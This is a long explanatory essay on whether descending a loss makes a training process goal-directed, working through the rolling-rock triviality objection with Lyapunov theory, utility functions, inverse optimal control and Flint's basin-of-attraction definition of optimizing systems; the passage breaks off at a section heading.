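# Does descending a loss make a system goal-directed? The triviality objection

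## What is the triviality objection?

The triviality objection is that a system does not have a goal merely because it reduces some quantity. Engineers train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, by changing those numbers to reduce a measure of error. Some people conclude that the training process has the goal of making the error small. The objector replies that a rock rolling downhill also reduces a quantity, its height, but has no goal. If reducing a quantity were enough, almost everything that settles down would have a goal, and calling something goal-directed would be trivial.

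### Loss, gradient descent and a ball in a valley

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. A loss is a function that gives each setting of the parameters a single number, which is low when the network does well on its training examples. For a model that predicts prices, the loss can be the average squared gap between the predicted and the observed price. Gradient descent is the usual algorithm for making the loss small. A computer works out the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss along each parameter, and then shifts every parameter a little way against its slope:

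new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

Take a model with one parameter, θ, and the loss (θ − 3)². At θ = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. Each step uses only the slope at the current point, so with a step size of 0.1 the new parameter is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step gives 1.08 and a loss of about 3.69, and further steps bring θ closer to 3, where the slope is zero.

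This rule does not always lower the loss. A step size of 1.1 would move θ from 0 to 6.6 and raise the loss to 12.96. Engineers also rarely compute the exact gradient. In stochastic gradient descent, which the Towson University course page *Gradient Descent* presents alongside the rule above, they approximate it from training data, so a single step can raise the loss. Over many steps of sensible size, the loss mostly falls, which is enough for the argument.

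Teachers often compare gradient descent to a ball rolling down a hill. A thesis chapter, also called *Gradient descent*, makes the same comparison but cautions that "you need to play the role of gravity", meaning that the programmer has to supply the push that gravity gives the ball.

A ball in a valley also illustrates the remaining terms. The ball and valley form a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states (here, the ball's positions and velocities) with a rule for how the state changes over time. Rest at the bottom is an attractor because the system approaches it from all nearby states. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the ball ends up there. The *basin of attraction* glossary entry on Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water flows to the lowest point.

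A Lyapunov function is a function of the state that never increases as the system runs. The ball's total mechanical energy, from its motion and height together, is one because friction only removes energy. Its height alone is not, since the ball can overshoot the bottom and climb part of the way up the far side. Training is also a dynamical system, with the parameters as its state. For plain gradient descent with exact gradients and small enough steps, the loss is a Lyapunov function. Mathematicians have proved that a very wide class of systems has such a function.

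### The claim that training has an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a careful version of the claim under attack. It calls a system an optimizer if the system internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. The paper counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters and improve them with respect to an objective. When the trained network might also be an optimizer, the paper calls the learning algorithm the "base optimizer" and its criterion the "base objective". It uses "goal" to mean what a system optimizes for, and describes the conventional base optimizer as a gradient descent process "with the goal of creating a model" for some task.

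Later sources also call gradient descent an optimizer. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger spoke of "some optimizer, a gradient descent process, a training process or whatever". An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, describes gradient descent as the base optimizer and cites the 2019 definition.

The 2019 paper makes a narrower claim than the label suggests. It defines an optimizer by its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. The paper grants that any system, even a brick, arguably has a "behavioral objective", the objective that its behaviour appears to optimize. For a brick, this might assign 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to anything else, which the paper considers neither interesting nor useful. It treats the base optimizer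 as a plain algorithm, not an intelligent agent, and treats whether the trained network optimizes for anything as a separate question. A footnote concedes that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives, although the paper assumes that search gives enough structure to expect them.

A rolling rock therefore does not refute the definition as written, since the rock searches through nothing and stores no objective. (One can also question whether gradient descent searches, since it holds only one setting of the parameters at a time and adjusts it slightly.) The objection applies instead to the looser inference that training aims at low loss simply because it lowers the loss. Everyday vocabulary makes this inference easy. The thesis chapter *Gradient descent*, for instance, describes a loss function as one that "defines a goal relative to data", and a reader who hears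 the loss called a goal can assume that a process that lowers it is pursuing that goal.

### Having a goal and being an agent

A system is goal-directed if it behaves for the sake of an outcome. Most accounts of agency require more. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition with four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and co-workers. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has some goal or norm, and adapts its behavior in light of that goal. A bird flapping its wings meets the second condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Having a goal is only one of the four conditions, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which proposes a formal measure, likewise treats goal-directedness as "a key aspect of agency".

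Philosophers who write about teleology, the study of ends and goals, make a similar distinction. In *Teleology* (2024), Matthew Tugby suggests that snake plants and thermostats are arguably goal-directed and that the water cycle might be. He adds that scientists who explain things by their functions do not imply that all such systems are purposeful agents.

If descending a loss is not enough for having a goal, it is also not enough for agency, on any account where agency includes having a goal. But pointing out that gradient descent is obviously not an agent neither answers the objection nor supports it, because someone can agree and still ask whether training is directed at anything.

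The literature does not consistently distinguish agency from goal-directedness. Abel and colleagues define agency as a capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, which other writers would accept as a definition of goal-directedness. *Optimization*, a wiki page by Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, distinguishes agents from a ball rolling into a valley by saying that agents are "trying", a word that could refer to either property. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint classes both the ball in its valley and a running gradient-descent program as "optimizing systems", and treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class.

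### The argument, premise by premise

The objection has the form of a reduction to absurdity:

1. Training a neural network descends a loss.
2. Whatever descends a quantity pursues a goal, namely low values of that quantity.
3. A rock rolling downhill descends a quantity.
4. So the rock pursues a goal.
5. That is absurd: the rock pursues no goal.

The statement about the rock's goal follows from premises 2 and 3. Premise 3 is ordinary physics, whether the decreasing quantity is the rock's height on a steady slope or its mechanical energy on a bumpy one. If the conclusion is absurd, the objector must reject premise 2, the claim that descent suffices for a goal. The premise about training is not needed for the contradiction. The argument under attack combines it with premise 2 to conclude that training pursues a goal.

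The rock is a counterexample only to the sufficiency claim, which holds that every system that descends a quantity is goal-directed. One system that descends a quantity and has no goal is enough to refute that claim. Training may still have a goal because of some other feature that the rock lacks, and descent may still be necessary for goal-directedness. Similarly, fever is not sufficient for malaria, since influenza also causes fever, but a feverish patient may still have malaria, and the doctor needs another test to find out.

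Descent might still be weak evidence of a goal, as fever is of malaria. The more often systems without goals also descend something, the weaker that evidence is. In the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization*, the mathematician Stephen Wright remarks that much of computational science rests on the tendency of physical and biological systems to follow optimization principles. If nearly every system descends something, descent is almost no evidence of a goal.

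Hardly anyone states the sufficiency claim outright, but similar claims are common. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) starts by observing that in goal-directed behaviour "a large number of possible initial states end up in the pursued goal". The ball in its valley fits this description, although the paper also expects goal-directed agents to get around obstacles. Tugby reports that Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), seemed content to cite a weighted roulette wheel and a magnetic compass as goal-directed.

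In philosophy the objection usually targets a stronger condition than descent. Ernest Nagel and other mid-century philosophers analysed goal-directedness as behaviour that reaches its end by various routes and compensates for disturbances. Tugby discusses two counterexamples, a ball that returns to the bottom of a bowl whenever someone nudges it and a pendulum that swings back to its lowest point after a gust of wind. Both systems restore an equilibrium and seem to meet the analysis.

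The claim of absurdity in premise 5 needs some defence, because it rests on an intuition about what the word "goal" covers, and Tugby himself doubts that such intuitions can support firm conclusions. An objector can instead argue that attributing a goal to training is trivial. If rocks, pendulums and cooling cups of coffee all have goals in the same sense as training does, then it may be true that training has a goal, but this adds nothing to what the loss curve already shows about training.

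A related but broader worry about triviality does not depend on descent. Abel and colleagues observe that every system with outputs can pass as goal-directed if the observer is free to choose the goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°". A rock fits the goal of rolling down a hill and also the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Unlike an invented goal, the rock's descent is a measurable fact that could have been otherwise, so a condition that rules out invented goals may still count the rolling rock as goal-directed.

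### Hobbes on falling stones

The complaint dates back at least to the seventeenth century. In the chapter *Of Darkness from Vain Philosophy and Fabulous Traditions* of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes attacks the physics of "the Schools", the university followers of Aristotle, who explained that heavy bodies sink because they are heavy. He reports that they define heaviness as an endeavour to go to the centre of the earth. The cause of sinking is then "an endeavour to be below", which Hobbes says is the same as saying that bodies descend because they do. He also mocks the idea that stones and metals have desires or can tell where they want to be, or that a pane of glass is less safe in the window than falling into the street.

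Hobbes makes two complaints. The first is that stones have no desires and cannot pick out a destination. In an earlier chapter, *Of Imagination*, he explains why people attribute desires to them: people measure all other things by themselves, and so credit a moving body with their own weariness and wish for rest. His second complaint is that the Schools' explanation is circular. They inferred the endeavour from the fall and then used it to explain the fall. Someone who infers from a falling loss that training aims at low loss, and then explains the falling loss by that aim, is reasoning in the same circle.

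Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, quotes the passage and argues that jokes of this kind work only against "mentalism", the view that goal-directed things literally have minds. John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan, whose model Kodaj discusses, offer an account without minds. They imagine a rock with a bare disposition to take, at each moment, the path that moves it fastest toward its natural place. Kodaj rejects their model too, but because of counterexamples, not because stones cannot want things. His point weakens the circularity complaint less, since that complaint applies to any account that identifies the goal from the descent alone.

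### Three ways to reply

One response is to accept the conclusion and say that perhaps the rock does have a goal, in a thin sense. Tugby asks why philosophers should not count the ball in the bowl as goal-directed, but less so than a homing missile because it returns from only a narrow range of circumstances. He leaves readers to judge this idea. If we accept it, "training has a goal" means very little until someone measures how much more goal-directed training is than the ball.

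Most of the cybernetic tradition responded by adding a condition. To exclude the pendulum and the ball, Nagel required that the relevant variables of a goal-directed system be independent of one another, so that no law of nature ties them together in advance. Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that an optimizer search internally over a represented objective plays a similar role. Any such condition has to exclude the rock, and for those who count thermostats and plants as goal-directed, it must not exclude them too. Whether training meets the condition is a separate question.

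**Some deny that behaviour settles whether a system is goal-directed**, and so reject the sufficiency claim. Tugby thinks that attempts to reduce goal-directedness to patterns of behaviour fail, and that in many cases it rests on real and irreducible powers of things. Others think it depends on who is describing the system. *Agents and Devices* (2018) considers the supposition that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground". This doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola, and Newtonian physics predicts the path more easily. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states.

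A single writer can combine these replies. In *Intentions*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky first says that a ball rolling down a slope is not trying to do anything, even though it seems to get around obstacles. He then adds that a system with a goal needs persistence and some image or description of the state it wants. A paragraph later he calls it futile to ask whether machines that meet these conditions "really" want anything, because the distinction exists only in an observer's mind. He notes that physicists can predict the ball's path perfectly by describing the ball as a machine whose goal is to reduce its own energy.

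## Which systems descend something?

A single rock shows that descent does not suffice for having a goal. To show that descent is hardly even evidence of a goal, the objector needs the broader premise that every dissipative system (one that loses energy as it runs) descends some potential. Mathematicians have shown that, under mild conditions, a system that settles down to rest always descends some function of its state, but a system that keeps returning to the same states does not.

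### The ball with friction and without it

Let x be the position of a ball in a valley, v its velocity and V(x) its potential energy, with the ball's mass set to 1. Let γ be the strength of friction. Newton's law gives

dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −V′(x) − γv.

The total energy is E = ½v² + V(x), and its rate of change is

dE/dt = v · dv/dt + V′(x) · v = −γv².

Since v² is never negative, the energy never rises, so E is a Lyapunov function. It is not a strict one, because a strict Lyapunov function falls at every state except an equilibrium. If V(x) = x² and γ = 2, a ball released from rest at x = 1 has v = 0 at that instant, so dE/dt = 0, although the slope is about to set the ball moving. The ball then runs past the bottom to about x = −0.043, where it stops before turning round, and the energy again stops falling for an instant.

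This matters because the standard theorem has a weaker conclusion when the function is not strict. *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025) gives a version in which a Lyapunov function guarantees that states near the equilibrium stay near it, but only a strict one guarantees that they converge to it. LaSalle's invariance principle can establish convergence without a strict function. Under this principle, a trajectory confined to a bounded region approaches the largest set of states where dE/dt = 0 and where the system can remain. For the ball, dE/dt = 0 means v = 0. To remain at v = 0, the ball must also have no acceleration, so V′(x) = 0. If the valley is flat only at its lowest point, the ball ends up there.

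Some mathematicians use "strict" in a weaker sense, for a function that stays constant only when the system is at rest. *Global Well-Posedness and Asymptotic Behavior of Energy-Damped Subquintic Wave Equations* (2026) proves that the energy of a damped wave is strict in this sense, so if the energy stays constant over a period, the wave does not move during it. The paper concludes that the wave is a "gradient dynamical system". The definition of this term does not require the state to move straight down a slope, and it does not ensure convergence. *Long time behaviors for 3D cubic damped Klein-Gordon equations in inhomogeneous mediums* (2015), which uses a similar definition, notes that some bounded solutions of such systems never converge to an equilibrium.

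The ball also has a function that is strict in the stronger sense. An example in Bárta's *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* shows how to find one: double the energy and add a small mixed term. With the numbers above,

W = 2x² + v² + xv and dW/dt = −2v² − (x + v)² − x².

This rate is negative unless x and v are both zero. At the moment of release it is −2, while the energy's rate of change is 0. W's only merit is that it decreases without pausing, and nobody would propose it as the ball's goal.

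Without friction, γ = 0 and dE/dt = 0, so the ball swings between the same two heights forever. The course note *Conservative and gradient systems* states that a system conserves E exactly when the gradient of E is perpendicular to the direction of motion at every state. A rock falling in a vacuum also conserves energy, because it gains speed as it loses height. If it lands on a perfectly elastic floor, it bounces back to where it started.

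The frictionless ball still has a Lyapunov function if the definition requires only that the function never increase. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* uses that definition and shows that conservative systems and systems with a Lyapunov function share a mathematical form under mild technical assumptions. But every system has a Lyapunov function in this sense, because a constant function never increases. The objector's premise therefore has content only if the definition requires the function to decrease.

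### Every system that settles has a descending function

Aleksandr Lyapunov's method runs from a function to stability: find a suitable function that falls, and the equilibrium is stable. The converse theorems run the other way. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, traces their history. In 1949 José Luis Massera considered an equilibrium that is asymptotically stable, which means that nearby states stay nearby and converge to it. He assumed that the law of motion is continuously differentiable and either does not change with time or repeats periodically. For the unchanging case his function is

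V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|φ(τ, x)|) dτ.

Here φ(τ, x) is the system's state at time τ after starting from x, the bars denote its distance from the equilibrium, and α is a suitably chosen continuous function. The integral applies α to this distance and adds up the results over the whole future trajectory. As the system runs, less of the trajectory remains, so V falls at the rate α(|x|). For the flow dx/dt = −x, which carries x to x·e^(−τ), choosing α(s) = s² gives V = ½x², and choosing α(s) = s⁴ gives V = ¼x⁴.

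Kurzweil and Massera strengthened the theorem in separate papers in 1956. They needed the law of motion only to be continuous, and they obtained a smooth function, meaning one that can be differentiated any number of times. They did require convergence to be uniform, so that it does not depend on when the system starts, but this holds for any asymptotically stable system whose law does not change over time. Massera still assumed that each starting state has a single future, whereas Kurzweil allowed several.

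Asymptotic stability is essential. Kellett points out that an equilibrium that is merely stable, so that nearby states stay near without converging, may have no Lyapunov function that depends on the state alone. If nearby states also converge to the equilibrium, Zubov's construction gives a Lyapunov function on exactly its basin of attraction, with a value of 0 at the equilibrium that approaches 1 at the basin's edge.

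Together with Lyapunov's own theorem, these results show that, for a system with an unchanging law, an equilibrium is asymptotically stable if and only if the system has a strict Lyapunov function with its minimum there. So someone who learns only that a process descends some function has learned only that it settles.

### When descent is steepest descent

Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving in the steepest direction, but this may not distinguish it from an arbitrary system that settles, because which direction is steepest depends on how we measure distance. A metric assigns lengths and angles to small steps from each state, and the steepest direction is the one that lowers a function most per unit of length. If the metric makes steps along one axis longer, the steepest direction turns away from that axis.

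In *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) consider a law of motion du/dt = −F(u), where F is continuous, and a continuously differentiable function E that falls at every state where F is not zero. They prove that on the set of all such states there is a metric in which F is exactly the gradient of E. The system then moves by steepest descent of E everywhere except at its rest points.

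The proof, which Bárta repeats in his later paper, is short. At each state, any small step splits into a part along the direction of motion and a part along the surface on which E is constant. The proof defines a metric that makes these two parts perpendicular and sets the squared length of F equal to the rate at which E falls. In this metric, the system moves in the direction of steepest descent, at the speed gradient descent requires. E must be strictly decreasing because the squared length of F has to be positive. Lengths along the constant-E surface can be chosen freely, so many metrics work.

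Bárta shows that one can't extend the metric to a rest point that trajectories approach in a spiral, but can extend it to a rest point that meets certain non-degeneracy conditions. In a gradient system, the matrix that governs small motions near such a rest point has only real eigenvalues, which rule out oscillation. The ball with γ = 2 oscillates as it settles, so it is a gradient system at every state except rest. This exception does little to separate training from the ball, since the ball still follows the steepest way down at every moment before it comes to rest.

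Bárta extends the theorem to many partial differential equations, which describe things like heat and waves. He also cites earlier work that found a metric to fit a particular equation, including a 1998 paper by Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto on the Fokker–Planck equation. This equation describes how a cloud of particles spreads when a force pushes them and random collisions scatter them. The three mathematicians showed that the cloud descends its free energy, which is its average potential energy minus the temperature times its entropy. Their metric, the Wasserstein metric, measures the distance between two clouds by how far one would have to carry the particles to turn one cloud into the other. In a short time step h, the new cloud approximately minimizes

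½ (distance from the old cloud)² + h × free energy,

and the approximation becomes exact as h shrinks to zero. Even ink spreading through water thus follows a steepest descent.

### Cycles, chaos and other exceptions

A system that returns to an earlier state cannot have descended any function of its state on the way, because the function would have to be lower at the end than at the start, although the two states are the same. This rules out the frictionless ball and many systems that lose energy. A pendulum clock loses energy to friction, but a falling weight replaces it, and the pendulum settles into a steady swing.

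The approach to such a cycle can still be a descent. Let r be the distance from a centre, with dr/dt = r(1 − r²), while the state circles the centre at constant speed. Then r tends to 1, the radius of the cycle, from any start except the centre. The function (1 − r²)² falls at the rate 4r²(1 − r²)² during the approach and is zero on the cycle. It depends on the state's distance from the cycle but not on its position around the cycle.

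Charles Conley generalized this division in the 1970s to every continuous flow on a compact state space (in ordinary space, one that is bounded and includes its boundary). A state is chain-recurrent if the system can return to it by following the flow for long stretches with arbitrarily small jumps in between. Conley proved that every such flow has a complete Lyapunov function, which falls along every trajectory outside the chain-recurrent set and is constant on each connected piece of that set. Giesl and Hafstein (2015) describe this result as the furthest extension of the converse theorems. For the frictionless ball, the function never falls, because small jumps lead from each orbit to its neighbours, so all the states below a given energy form one chain-recurrent piece.

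Chaotic attractors are exceptions for the same reason. The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of air heated from below, contract every volume of their state space at a constant rate. They are dissipative in this sense, which is different from losing energy. Trajectories approach a bounded attractor but wander over it irregularly and never settle. A complete Lyapunov function can fall during the approach, but it is constant on the attractor.

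So the objector's premise is false if "dissipative" only means losing energy to friction or contracting volumes. It is true of systems that come to rest, and of the approach to a cycle or a chaotic attractor. These cases still form a very large class, which includes every example the objector needs.

### One flow, many potentials

Suppose someone watches a system settle and wants to infer what it aims at. Take a state with two coordinates and the flow

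dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −2y.

In the ordinary metric, this flow is steepest descent of f = ½x² + y², whose slopes are x and 2y. The same flow is also steepest descent of g = x² + y² in the metric diag(2, 1), where the squared length of a small step is 2dx² + dy². The slopes of g are 2x and 2y, and the gradient in this metric is found by halving the slope along x, which again gives x and 2y.

These functions differ by more than a change of scale, because they disagree about which states are better:

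| State | f = ½x² + y² | g = x² + y² |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 0.9) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If lower values are better, (1, 0) is better than (0, 0.9) under f and worse under g, though both functions have their minimum at (0, 0). Since ax² + by² decreases along this flow for any positive a and b, we can choose a and b to rank these two states either way and by any margin.

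Bárta gives a similar physical example, heat flowing in a body whose surface is held at temperature zero. The temperature pattern descends the total squared temperature gradient in the usual metric, and it also descends the total squared temperature in a metric that gives less weight to rapidly varying patterns. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022), in *Existence of Complete Lyapunov Functions with Prescribed Orbital Derivative*, prove that one can even prescribe how fast a complete Lyapunov function falls on any compact region outside the chain-recurrent set.

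If a goal is an end state, watching the flow settle at (0, 0) identifies it, but if a goal is a ranking of all states, the flow shows only part of it. Every strict Lyapunov function ranks later states on a trajectory below earlier ones, but (1, 0) and (0, 0.9) lie on different trajectories, so the flow doesn't determine which of them ranks lower.

When a system has several resting places, its flow may not show which is best. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* includes an example with the potential V = x₁²(x₁ − 1)² + x₂², which has two equally deep valleys, at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1. Multiplying the slope along x₁ by e^(x₁) and stretching the metric along x₁ by the same factor leaves the flow unchanged but makes the valley at x₁ = 1 deeper than the other. An observer who sees the state come to rest at x₁ = 0 therefore cannot tell whether it has reached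 one of two equally good outcomes or got stuck in the worse one.

Fixing the metric in advance removes most of this freedom. If a flow is steepest descent in the ordinary metric, the flow determines the potential up to an added constant. The claim that a flow is steepest descent also becomes easy to refute, since a flow that spirals into its rest point is not steepest descent of anything in the ordinary metric. Plain gradient descent fixes the metric because the programmer's update rule subtracts the ordinary gradient. Someone who knows the rule can reconstruct the loss from the parameter changes at every setting, but they cannot learn the rule by watching the parameters settle.

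### Utility functions and optimal controllers

Decision theorists have a similar problem. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and according to coherence arguments, anyone with consistent preferences acts as if to maximize the expected value of some such function. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, observes that we learn little from this if an outcome can be an entire history of the universe. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches. If a utility function assigns 1 to the history in which the robot twitches just as it does and 0 to every other, the robot maximizes utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that for any observed behaviour, some utility function rates the history containing it above all others.

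The objection to treating training as goal-directed has the same form as an argument by Shah about utility maximization. In Ronny Fernandez's reconstruction, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function does not imply goal-directedness. Fernandez accepts the argument but thinks it leaves out a connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* disputes Shah's conclusion but grants that any behaviour fits some utility function. Neither reply shows that a system has a goal just because it maximizes some utility function.

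Shah's result is even more permissive than the Lyapunov theorems, because a history contains more information than a state. A pendulum on a steady cycle descends no function of its state, but the number of swings it has completed keeps rising, and a utility function over histories can reward that number. Utility functions over snapshots of the world exclude more behaviour, but Shah warns that they cannot express everything people care about. Whether someone has kept a promise, for example, depends on what happened earlier.

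Control engineers met the problem when they asked which loss a given controller minimizes. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a 1965 report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler warn that without restrictions the question is trivial, because every control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some loss function. They follow Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 restricted the question to linear systems with one control variable, a constant linear control law and a quadratic loss. He also required that the control be able to steer the system to any state and that the whole state be measurable. Under these conditions, a controller is optimal only if it is stable and its feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components.

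A one-variable case shows how much this excludes. Suppose dx/dt = u and the controller sets u = −kx. For every positive k, the controller brings x to zero and minimizes the total over time of k²x² + u², so every stabilizing controller of this form is optimal for some cost. Now suppose the system is unstable without control, with dx/dt = x + u. The controller u = −1.5x still stabilizes it, since dx/dt becomes −0.5x. But this controller can minimize the total of qx² + u² only if q = −0.75, which makes the qx² term lower farther from zero. For the controller to be optimal with q ≥ 0, k must be at least 2.

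The restriction disappears if the cost may contain a product of state and control. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear system with nondynamic feedback, in which the control depends only on the current state, is then optimal for some quadratic cost. One such cost for the controller above is (u + 1.5x)². It is zero whenever the controller follows its own rule, u = −1.5x, so the controller minimizes it by doing what it already does. Hubinger and colleagues' brick is optimal in the same way.

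Obermayer and Muckler note that if a system incurs a positive penalty at every state except its equilibrium, and the total future penalty is finite near the equilibrium, then that total is a Lyapunov function. Massera's integral has this form, with weighted distance as the penalty. The penalty, like the potential, is not unique. Obermayer and Muckler cite a 1958 result by Sherman that, for normally distributed signals, the predictor with the smallest mean squared error is also the best by any other symmetric measure that grows with the error.

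### Functions fixed before or after the fact

Massera's function is constructed from the system's future trajectories, and the twitching robot's utility function from the robot's actual history. Someone who constructs a function this way cannot use it to predict the behaviour, because the behaviour determined the function. Hobbes's complaint about stones that endeavour to be below applies fully here.

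If a function is chosen in advance, the claim that a system minimizes it can turn out to be false. Obermayer and Muckler describe a 1960 study in which Leonard chose a criterion, mean squared tracking error, and then tested whether human operators came close to minimizing it. He varied the parameters of mathematical models of the operators to find the smallest error each model allowed, and compared it with people's actual scores. The scores were similar except for aileron control in a simulated F-80, where the pilot had controlled the ailerons loosely and concentrated on pitch. Obermayer and Muckler instead assumed that operators optimize something and computed what it might be. They called the data inconclusive.

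The loss in neural-network training is like Leonard's criterion in that engineers write it down before the run, and whether it then falls is an empirical question. Unlike Massera's function, the loss also affects how the system changes. If an engineer replaces the loss halfway through training, the parameters take a different course, whereas choosing another Lyapunov function for a ball leaves the ball's motion unchanged. So the claim that training descends its loss is stronger than the claim that training descends some function.

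But the rock passes the same test. A physicist can write down the rock's energy before anyone releases it, and predict from the slope and the friction where it will come to rest. The energy also matters to the motion in the way the loss does, because changing the shape of the hill changes where the rock rolls.

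## Do basin-of-attraction definitions exclude the rock?

Basin-of-attraction definitions do not exclude a rock that rolls into a valley. A falling quantity is a poor test for a goal, so these definitions are based instead on how many starting points lead to a system's destination and whether the system still arrives after someone interferes. Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* builds a definition from these features, and it classes a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one. Most of the trouble with his definition arises because the person applying it must choose which end states count as the target and which features of the system count as part of its state.

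### Flint's definition and his verdicts

An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, tends to evolve towards a small target set from any starting point in a larger basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. The definition applies to whole systems. Flint imagines builders in a sealed chamber with food, timber and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders rebuild it the next day, so the chamber as a whole still tends towards a finished house.

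Flint proposes three measures for such systems. Robustness is the number of dimensions along which the system can absorb disturbances, and how large those disturbances can be. Duality is how clearly one can separate an engine that does the optimizing from the object it works on. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic, while a tree is not, because no part of it grows the rest. (A reader objected that a well-built AI would also survive damage to its own servers, and Flint agreed that duality is a poor sign of whether a system contains an AI.) A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target. Such a change to the robot's memory can do this, but a change to a ball generally cannot.

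He applies the definition to these cases, among others:

| System | Target set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball at a lowest point | Weakly optimizing |
| The same ball, with a robot programmed to get it to the bottom | Ball at a lowest point | More strongly optimizing |
| Tree in a sealed plot | Any fully grown tree | Optimizing and highly robust |
| Moving billiard balls | None that survives a nudge | Not optimizing |
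| Satellite in orbit | None, since a pushed satellite stays in its new orbit | Not optimizing |
| Capped bottle of water | Water inside the bottle, which is also the whole basin | Not optimizing |
| The universe | States of maximum entropy, which are nearly all states | Not optimizing, or extremely weakly |

Flint also mentions a rock, but his sits on a beach. Its molecules stay bound together, but it doesn't move from a wide range of states into a narrow one, so it fails the definition for the same reason as the capped bottle. The same rock on a slope above a hollow meets the definition.

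The ball can recover from only a few kinds of disturbance. It recovers from changes to its position and velocity, but it would stop rolling if someone turned it into a cube, and a barrier halfway down the slope would hold it there. A capable robot could lift the ball over the barrier. Flint concludes that robustness varies continuously from the ball alone to the ball with the robot, with no sharp line between systems that optimize and systems that do not.

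This scale doesn't always rank the system with the robot above the ball. Flint notes that the robot adds new weaknesses. Flipping a single bit in its memory could disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change would keep a ball from reaching the bottom. The system with the robot is more robust only if barriers matter more than flipped bits.

Flint does not think every optimizing system is goal-directed, so the rock is a counterexample to his definition only if the definition is used as a test for goal-directedness.

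### The square-root program

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on f(x) = (x² − 2)². The slope of f is 4x(x² − 2), and the step size is 0.001, so each pass through the loop computes

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

The estimate starts at 1, moves to 1.004, and then to about 1.00798. After roughly 1,300 steps, the slope falls below 10⁻⁸ and the program stops. Flint points out that if someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next step begins to correct the damage, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer.

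He acknowledges that only the estimate is robust in this way. If someone overwrites the step size with 1, an estimate of 1 goes to 5, then to −455, and its magnitude keeps growing without limit.

But Flint also says that the starting estimate can be "any number whatsoever", and this is wrong:

| Start | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The slope is zero, so the program stops at once and returns 0 |
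| 1 | The estimate rises to √2 |
| −1 | The estimate falls to −√2 |
| 20 | The estimate jumps to −11.84 and ends at −√2 |
| 21.5 | The estimate jumps to −18.08, then to 5.42, and ends at √2 |
| 23 | The estimate jumps to −25.48, then to 40.5, and diverges |

The boundary is at √502, or about 22.4. A step from there takes x exactly to −x, and the next step takes it back. If x starts any farther out, each step is larger than the last.

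The definition still works after this correction, because Flint says every basin is finite. We can put both roots in the target set and take the basin to be the starts between −22.4 and 22.4, except 0 and the few others that land on or extremely close to it. It is harder to say whether this basin is broad, because the answer depends on how we measure it. Flint counts every number the computer can represent as a starting configuration. A standard floating-point variable has as many values between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, and as many again between 4 and 8, so a great many of its values are very large or very small. Almost half lie beyond ±22.4, and almost half are so close to zero that the slope is already below the stopping threshold and the program returns them unchanged. Fewer than 2% lead to a root. If we instead measure length along the number line from −22.4 to 22.4, nearly every start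 leads to one.

Flint also claims that a disturbed run gives the same answer as an undisturbed one, bit for bit, if it has time to converge to machine precision. The program as written stops before reaching that precision. A run that approaches √2 from below ends about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ under it, and a run from above ends about as far over it, so their answers differ in the ninth decimal place. When a reader asked about the last digit, Flint conceded that most numerical algorithms are less stable than he had claimed.

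Another reader pointed out that the definition misses programs that optimize in one go. A program could differentiate f symbolically, solve the resulting equation algebraically and print √2. It would solve the same problem without moving an estimate towards anything.

### Choosing the target set

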